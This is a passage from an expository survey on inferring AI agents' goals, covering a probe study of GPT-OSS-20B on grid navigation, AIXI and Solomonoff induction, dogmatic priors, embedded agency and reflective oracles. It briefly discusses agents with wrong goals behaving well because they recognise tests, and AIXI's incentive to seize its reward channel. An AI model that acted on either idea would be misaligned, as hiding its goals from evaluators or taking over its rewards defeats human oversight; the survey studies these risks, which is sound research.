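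*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to navigate to a goal square on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with 10 runs on each of 300 grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the goal.

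Other results were harder to explain by a single goal. When the grid had a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who saw only the moves might well conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to decode the contents of each grid cell from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. They treated its output as the model's beliefs and asked which moves would have been best if those beliefs were true. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Many of the failures may therefore come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a weak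 commitment to the goal.

But the evidence that the decoded map guides the model is thin. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. If the decoded map captured how the model represents the grid, it should predict the moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the probe's output, which is limited to one position for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improves the match, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal. Changing the internal activity at a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, did not change the model's choices, which changed only when they altered all the layers at once.

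### What makes a goal identifiable

If an agent is known to be rational, watching it in more environments helps a great deal in identifying its goals. For example, the operator's decision to inspect at a fault probability of 0.2 is compatible with a wide range of costs, and only varying the probability revealed their ratio of 10 to 3 to 1. New environments help only if the candidate goals would lead to different actions in them. An operator for whom a breakdown costs 10 and one for whom it costs 20 behave differently only when the probability of a fault is between 1/17 and 1/7, so thousands of trials outside that range would not distinguish them.

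Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which such experiments can in principle identify a goal. The agent must see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and carry its goal over perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which they also cite, proves that differences between an agent's world model and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

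Other assumptions can make up for missing experiments. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) starts from a list of candidate goals and examples of how agents pursue each one, including badly. It learns a policy for each goal from the examples, then checks which policy best predicts a new agent's moves. This copes with systematic mistakes, but somebody has to supply the list and label the examples, so the method can't discover a goal that isn't on the list.

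Looking inside the agent can settle cases that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls either way, but her decision procedure would show which explanation is right. An inspector would need to know what each part of the procedure represents, and for a neural network, researchers have to establish that by experiment.

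The impossibility result is a bigger problem for learning what people want than for checking an AI agent. An assistant has to act on the reward it infers, often in ways the person never would, so choosing the wrong pair can be disastrous even if that pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. A developer who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation could decide whether to deploy it without settling on one explanation of its behaviour.

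In practice, developers see an agent in only a small fraction of those situations, and two explanations that fit all the test results may predict different behaviour afterwards. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with the wrong goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. More tests will not expose such an agent if it can recognise them. The developer would need either tests that the agent can't tell from real use or evidence from inside the agent. The work on GPT-OSS-20B shows that this internal evidence is hard to interpret even when the goal is a single square on a grid.

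## AIXI: universal prediction joined to exhaustive planning

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. A single formula specifies both its beliefs and its goal, so nobody has to infer them from its behaviour. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) begins by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Playing perfect chess would then be trivial, but driving a car would not, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. An agent that knows the probabilities in its environment can find the best policy by backward induction. AIXI knows only that some computer program could generate its environment, so it replaces the unknown probabilities with a mixture of all the computable possibilities and plans as if that mixture were correct.

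### Predicting with every program

The mixture comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and toss a coin to choose each bit of the program it runs. A particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its chances. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence $x$ is the chance that the machine's output starts with $x$:

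$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk stands for any continuation. The predicted probability of a next symbol is the probability of the sequence with that symbol appended, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights.

This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58 next. A program for this formula is longer, so it starts with less weight. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$.

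If the shortest program for a sequence has $K$ bits, its prior weight is $2^{-K}$. The earlier bound of $-\ln w$ on excess surprise therefore limits the predictor's total surprise to $K \ln 2$, however long the sequence continues. Suppose the sequence is binary and the predictor always guesses the likelier symbol. When it guesses wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the total surprise grows by at least $\ln 2$. The predictor can therefore make at most $K$ wrong guesses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound on the probability the predictor assigns to incorrect symbols, which adds up to at most $K \ln 2$ over the whole sequence, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program.

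When the true process is random, the predictor can't foresee every outcome, but its probabilities still approach the true ones. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared differences between them is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}K\ln 2$, where $K$ is now the complexity of the true distribution. These bounds limit the total error but don't determine when the errors will happen.

Program lengths depend on the choice of $U$, called the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program, so changing machines adds at most a constant to $K$ and to the maximum number of mistakes. The choice therefore matters little for prediction in the long run.

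A mixture of two hypotheses shows how the weights work. A light flashes red or green once a minute. A 10-bit program treats each colour as a fair coin toss, and a 13-bit program gives the exact sequence of colours. The prior odds are $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-13}$, or 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. Those odds halve each time the light matches the longer program's prediction, because the shorter program gave that colour a probability of one half and the longer program gave it a probability of 1.

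| Flashes so far, all as the 13-bit program predicts | Odds, 10-bit to 13-bit | Probability that the next flash fits the 13-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 1 to 128 | 0.996 |

The odds are even after three flashes and favour the longer program after the fourth. Counting bits gives the same result. The coin-toss program doesn't fix the colours, so reproducing the data takes one extra bit per flash. Both descriptions are 13 bits long after three flashes, and the coin-toss description is longer after the fourth. But a single flash of the wrong colour would permanently eliminate the 13-bit program.

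### Adding actions

To turn the predictor into an agent, Hutter lets the programs respond to what the agent does. An environment is now a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and writes percepts $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, each of which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. The environment must be chronological, meaning that a percept can depend on the actions up to that step but not on later ones. At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

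$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read this from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. These percepts include the ones that the agent has already received, so programs that its experience has refuted don't count. The bracket holds the total reward from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$. Each $\sum_e$ then averages over what the agent might perceive, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action for that point. The two alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. This is backward induction over every possible future, with "$\arg\max$" returning the best first action instead of its value. (The weights don't need to add up to 1,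 since rescaling them all wouldn't change which action is best.)

Suppose the agent can now bet on the light. At each step it can either take a safe reward of 0.7 without looking, or bet that the flash will be the colour the 13-bit program predicts, which pays 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The first bet has an expected reward of only 0.556. But it also provides information, and the agent can go on betting until it loses once and then play safe. If the 13-bit program is correct, which has a probability of 1/9, this plan gains 0.3 at every step. If the light is random, the agent makes about two bets before it loses, at an average cost of 0.2 each. Over $m$ steps the expected gain from the plan is therefore about

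$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 0.3m \;-\; \tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.4,$$

which is positive from $m = 11$. With eleven steps left, the formula makes the agent bet immediately. With ten, the agent plays safe throughout and never finds out whether the light follows a pattern.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter turn their informal definition of intelligence into a formula, the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$:

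$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. Each environment sets its own goal by determining what earns reward. A chess computer such as Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations would score higher.

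AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. It can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no agent can do well in both. If these were the only possible environments, with lengths of 10 and 13 bits, AIXI would choose the action that leads to heaven in the shorter one. In the longer one, it would get no reward, while an agent that took the other action, which AIXI rates lower, would go to heaven.

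Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They imagine someone who points to twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" for each, and at first hands over the note whenever the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes", and the questioner will shoot them for saying it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive, but only by luck.

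Acting is also harder to learn than predicting. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by entering a 20-bit password. Whatever order it tries the passwords in, some password will take it more than a million attempts. A predictor watching a sequence of similar complexity would make at most a few dozen mistakes. Hutter concludes that no useful limit on an agent's errors can depend only on the complexity $K$ of its environment, because the number of errors can grow as $2^K$.

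AIXI is also incomputable. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever produce its next output, so nobody can calculate the sum over programs exactly. Hutter's computable variant, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps in each cycle. Hutter shows that it does at least as well as any other agent within those limits, in a sense that depends on what the agents can prove about their own performance. But each decision takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, and $2^l$ is more than $10^{30}$ when $l$ is just 100. The intelligence measure is incomputable for the same reason, and Legg and Veness (2011) look for ways to build a practical test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

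### Priors that experience never corrects

AIXI is incomputable, so no one can build it exactly, but it can still serve as an ideal. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem for that ideal. In the heaven-and-hell example, if the two programs were 13 and 10 bits long on a different machine, the other first action would be the intelligent one. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

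Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They choose any computable policy, however foolish, and construct a prior under which AIXI will follow it. Take the policy "repair the machine every morning". Let $\xi$ be the ordinary mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent does something other than repair the machine, and then gives zero reward for ever. The new mixture, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, is

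$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The agent then gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, the agent expects at most $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099, from any departure from the policy. Even if daily repairs are worth 0.3 and a better policy would be worth 0.9, the agent will go on repairing. Its experience can't change the probability it gives $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions as long as it keeps to the policy. The agent follows the policy for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so, which may be forever.

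Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad prior because the data arrive whatever it predicts. AIXI must act to get some of its data, and a bad prior can make those actions look too harmful to try. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but this result doesn't extend to the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. Under a "dogmatic" prior, which makes AIXI expect that deviating from this policy will very probably end all future reward, AIXI would follow it even though guessing at random would earn more. An agent that cared only about its next reward would abandon the policy, since the loss of later rewards wouldn't deter it.

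The result undermines the claims that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on the measure defined by another, and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, ranks close to the top on some machine's measure. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because if a rival acts differently at some point, some computable environment rewards the original policy forever from that point and gives the rival nothing.

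Ruling out strange reference machines would require a definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter call their own machine unnatural, but they note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition. Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine run on the new one with only a short interpreter would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs an interpreter of only 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Also limiting the length of the interpreter that runs the new machine's programs on an ordinary one would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but probably not one as simple as "do nothing".

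The other response is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. An agent with the dogmatic prior above would occasionally sample an environment without the punishment, skip a repair, and find that nothing terrible happened. But some punishments are real, and Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet that standard by falling into a trap, since every policy is equally good once escape is impossible.

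Exploration is safer where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. If an agent considers only Markov decision processes that allow such recovery, and plans further ahead as it ages, its performance approaches the best possible without any extra exploration. The designer of an agent for a world with irreversible mistakes has no such guarantee and must decide how much the agent should fear actions it has never tried. An agent that repairs a machine every morning because it fears untried actions would look the same to an outside observer as one that values repairs for their own sake.

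### Where the goal comes from

AIXI's formula contains no particular goal. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so whoever controls the rewards decides what it works towards. Hutter intended this, since people would be part of the agent's environment and would want to decide what counts as good. The agent has to learn what earns reward, just as it learns everything else about its environment. Rewarding the agent this way also gives it an incentive to take over the reward channel, which is one reason to look for alternatives.

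In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts, so the percepts need not include rewards. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens in the distant future makes little difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press the button eventually, but whichever step it chooses, pressing one step later would give a higher utility.

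The designer can now choose the goal freely but still has to define it in terms of the agent's actions and perceptions. Unlike Levine's utility functions, a goal defined this way can't refer to hidden states, so it can require that the agent's sensors show the machine to be sound, but not that the machine is sound.

General utility functions also raise the question of how to interpret programs that write a few percepts and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all such programs and remove them from the mixture, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally well represent ignorance, because a hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be incomplete.

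The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of one half that no further percept arrives, including the reward for that step. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, so an agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth

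$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\times 2^{-t}\times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and the agent should prefer action 1.

If silence means ignorance, the agent needs a rule for valuing futures that its hypothesis leaves open. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalised average that here amounts to assuming the worst outcome compatible with the hypothesis's predictions. The lowest possible reward in this example is 1, so the worst outcome is to receive 1 at every step after the silence begins. Always taking action 2 is then worth $1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, and the pessimistic agent takes the action that the other agent avoids as deadly. If the lowest possible reward were zero, the worst outcome would be to receive zero forever, and the two interpretations would agree.

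Under the death interpretation, adding the same constant to every reward can also change the agent's behaviour, which it normally wouldn't, because some histories end early. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, always taking action 1 is worth $-2$ and always taking action 2 is worth $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent now seeks the early end. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. A designer therefore has to decide explicitly how good or bad stopping is for the agent, and Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows this by giving finite histories their own utilities.

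Wyeth and Hutter don't settle which interpretation is right. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they also doubt that ignorance alone justifies pessimism. The pessimistic interpretation has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate its values from below under fairly general conditions. That isn't always possible when missing probability is treated as a chance of death.

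### AIXI at the top of a scale

Google DeepMind researchers have used AIXI to describe how far machine intelligence might go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. For example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the endpoint of this scale, and increasingly powerful systems could approach it but never reach it.

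The scale is meant to show that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level, and that AGI and ASI can be regions of a continuum without exact boundaries. Genewein and colleagues add that the fair comparison is between AIXI and a learning algorithm, not a trained model. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the tests cover more of the computable tasks, AIXI must eventually outperform it, provided AIXI has learned from the same data.

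Genewein and colleagues say they don't intend Legg and Hutter's measure to be taken literally, and they discuss several of its weaknesses, including that AIXI is incomputable and so can't exist in the computable worlds it considers. They say researchers often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. Given Leike and Hutter's results, this understates the problem. The choice does become irrelevant for prediction, but an agent with a dogmatic prior may never recover from it. "The endpoint" is therefore a different agent for each reference machine, and some of those agents do almost nothing.

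It is also unclear where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. If so, a system could score far above humans on this measure and still be worse than them at most of what people care about. The argument that AI won't stop at the human level seems to rest less on AIXI than on the practical advantages that Genewein and colleagues list, such as faster processing and the ability to copy a system along with everything it has learned.

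*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. Genewein and colleagues consider a related objection, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong test for systems that people will use in this one. They suggest that one could count only tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while a softer version would give such tasks more weight. Either way, someone would have to decide which tasks matter and how much, a decision the universal prior was meant to make unnecessary.

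## Agents that are part of the world they predict

AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment, but nothing in the environment can interfere with how it chooses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game who can hold every possible game in their head. Demski and Garrabrant call real agents embedded because they are part of the world they act on. A robot, for example, is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of that world. The world can also damage or alter the robot, and may contain copies of it.

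In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some of the rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to keep the robot out of those rooms, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. However often the robot had misbehaved there, AIXI would still assume that the robot would follow its plan the next time.

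An agent that does reason about itself as part of the world runs into a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a program that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

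If the program found a proof of the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", it would take the 5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the program can prove this by examining its own code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "a proof of this sentence would make it true" can also prove the sentence. So if the program searches long enough, it takes the 5.

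Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take the 10 has to divide by zero to calculate what it would get if it took the 5.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses doesn't work either. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor exactly. A second program could run the first and always write the symbol with the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the predictor should make only finitely many wrong predictions about it, but every prediction would be wrong. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable itself.

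Hutter's class of environments is slightly wider than the class of computable environments. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. Solomonoff's mixture belongs to the corresponding class of predictors, but AIXI's choices can't be approximated this way. To choose an action, AIXI has to determine which of two expected rewards is higher, and while both estimates are still rising, the lower one may overtake the other.

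AIXI's prior therefore gives zero weight $w$ to an environment that contains an AIXI agent. The bound of $-\ln w$ on excess surprise doesn't apply when $w$ is zero, so two AIXI agents that meet aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let a single universal distribution predict the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail but not proved it.

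Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment where each percept, 0 or 1, copies the agent's action. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily because a short program describes the copying, and AIXI's total surprise can't exceed $-\ln w$, where $w$ is that program's prior weight. But they prove that for the joint distribution, some sequence of actions makes the total surprise at the percepts grow without limit.

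AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given, while the joint distribution's hypotheses must also predict them. "The percept repeats the action" is therefore an incomplete hypothesis about the joint history unless it includes a rule for the actions. In the bad sequence, the actions follow no computable rule, so no program reproduces the whole history, and the weights may never settle on the hypothesis that percepts repeat actions.

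It helps to normalise the mixture, which means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total of those probabilities. The total can be less than 1 because, as with AIXI, some programs in the mixture stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised distribution learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct percept approaches 1.

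Together, the two results imply that the original distribution fails because it keeps giving a substantial probability to silence. If it gave much probability to the wrong echo, normalising wouldn't help. For example, if the right percept had probability 0.6, the wrong one 0.001 and silence 0.399, normalising would raise the right percept's probability to 0.998. But normalising amounts to assuming that the history will continue, which is questionable for an agent that its environment can destroy.

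Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions, whereas a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce the sequences that confuse it. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They also doubt that normalising is enough when the environment is random, though the question is open.

### A grain of truth

Joint AIXI has no guarantees about its own behaviour because its prior gives no weight to the true history, which includes that behaviour. Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth if it gives the truth positive weight. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player in a repeated game has such a prior, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

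The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies the other might follow and works out its own best response. If the first player's best policy is missing from the second player's list, we can add it. But that changes the second player's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy can start the process again.

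Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in 2015 called the reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. A program could therefore ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always said yes and would always output 1 if it always said no. The oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. This is consistent because the definition allows a random answer when the true probability equals $p$.

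If AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that can consult a reflective oracle, AIXI can be one of those programs. It then satisfies the grain-of-truth condition even when it meets other agents of the same kind. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate the oracle's answers and converge on them, though we may never be able to tell how close the approximations are. In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the solution to agents that predict their own actions, in a paper on limit-computable grains of truth for arbitrary computable games.

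### Predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an agent of this kind. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward if it then behaves as its policy mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but its planning can become deeper with experience. Once it has learned to predict that it will make one-step improvements, planning one step on top of that prediction is equivalent to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually matches AIXI if its policy mixture gives its actual policy some weight and a second, technical condition holds. Reflective oracles satisfy the first condition. Wyeth objects that the technical condition more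 or less assumes the conclusion, and gives an example where it fails.

Suppose an agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying put is worth 0, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth −10. If the agent gives itself a 90% chance of choosing to swim, it expects $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ from jumping in, so it stays where it is and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it treats swimming as its own decision rather than something to predict.

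Catt and colleagues conjectured that such failures occur only in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* refutes this by constructing a universal prior and a computable environment in which an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never comes to act optimally according to its own beliefs. The proof uses a prior like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. An agent that plans increasingly far ahead over time avoids the problem.

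However, planning like AIXI reintroduces the cleaning robot's problem. The robot needs to doubt that it will carry out its plans in a radioactive room, but the swimmer needs to trust that it will carry out its plans in the water. Wyeth published a proof that enough self-trust guarantees nearly optimal behaviour, but has since marked the proof as broken.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with a grain of truth. Its agents have beliefs about universes, where a universe $\lambda$ is a distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts. It therefore describes the agent's behaviour as well as everything else's. If $h$ is the history so far, the predicted probability of the next percept is

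$$\rho(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h, a_t)\,\lambda(e_t \mid h, a_t).$$

The action $a_t$ affects this prediction in two ways. It can influence the percept within each universe, and it changes the weights $w$ because the action is evidence about which universe the agent is in. Self-AIXI leaves out the second effect because it updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts and its beliefs about itself only on actions.

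An agent's own choices are evidence about what similar agents will do, such as other AI systems built on the same model. Occam's razor favours worlds that contain similar agents, because a program for a universe with two identical agents needs to include the agent's code only once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a proof that an agent's policy and its environment are never independent under Solomonoff's prior, whichever reference machine defines the prior.

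This may matter less in the long run than it seems. Wyeth argues that with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures and a single joint mixture assign the same probabilities to histories up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can then learn from experience that it is embedded, though its prior makes this less likely.

The framework can use either a reflective oracle or a new alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about its own predictions. A reflective oracle may arbitrarily assign the missing probability of a program that never halts to either symbol, whereas the inductor leaves it out. With the inductor, however, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a finite number of steps ahead at any time.

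### Playing against a copy

The clearest consequence for behaviour appears in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a game between an agent and its copy. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let $m$ be the probability that the two moves match. An agent that conditions on its own action expects $3m$ from cooperating and $m + 5(1-m) = 5 - 4m$ from defecting. It should therefore cooperate if

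$$3m > 5 - 4m, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.714.$$

The agents don't need to know from the start that they are copies. Suppose each assigns probability 0.1 to playing its copy and 0.9 to playing a stranger who is equally likely to cooperate or defect in every round. Each agent cares only about the current round. Since they are copies, their moves always match, and each match doubles the odds they assign to playing a copy.

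| Round | Odds, copy to stranger | Probability that the moves match | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.55 | defect |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 0.59 | defect |
| 3 | 4 to 9 | 0.65 | defect |
| 4 | 8 to 9 | 0.74 | cooperate |

They always cooperate from the fourth round on, but this depends on the prior. If the agents think a stranger might well defect forever, a long run of mutual defection gives them little evidence about whether they are copies, and they may never start cooperating.

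Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other's policy stayed fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore defines new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents also use the same distribution over possible universes to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently.

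This is hard to judge once both agents are certain to cooperate, because the probability that the other would defect if this one did is then zero divided by zero, as in the choice between the two bills. The solution is to take a limit. Suppose the agents both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the probability that the second agent defects, given that the first does, is $\varepsilon/\varepsilon = 1$, so cooperation is the best policy. If we assume instead that only the first agent ever defects, the same probability is 0 and defecting is better. The equilibrium therefore depends on beliefs that observation can't correct, because they are about defections that never happen.

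In repeated games whose payoffs the agents know, embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. This guarantee is much weaker in environments where the agents must also learn what earns reward, because dogmatic beliefs can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium.

### Causes and evidence

Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. The embedded agents follow this rule. Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action only by what the action causes. It should therefore defect even against a perfect copy of itself, because the two choose separately and neither choice affects the other. If the copy cooperates with probability $q$, defecting yields $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ and cooperating yields $3q$, so defecting is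 better by $1 + q$ for any value of $q$.

Causal decision theorists add that an action is not always worth taking just because it is evidence of a good outcome. Suppose a failing battery makes a robot both more likely to rest and more likely to break down, while resting itself only helps. Robots that rest will break down more often than others, so a robot that judged resting by this statistic would refuse to rest. The usual reply is that a robot that can check its battery already knows whether it is failing, so choosing to rest gives it no further evidence that it will break down. This reply works only for agents that know enough about their own condition.

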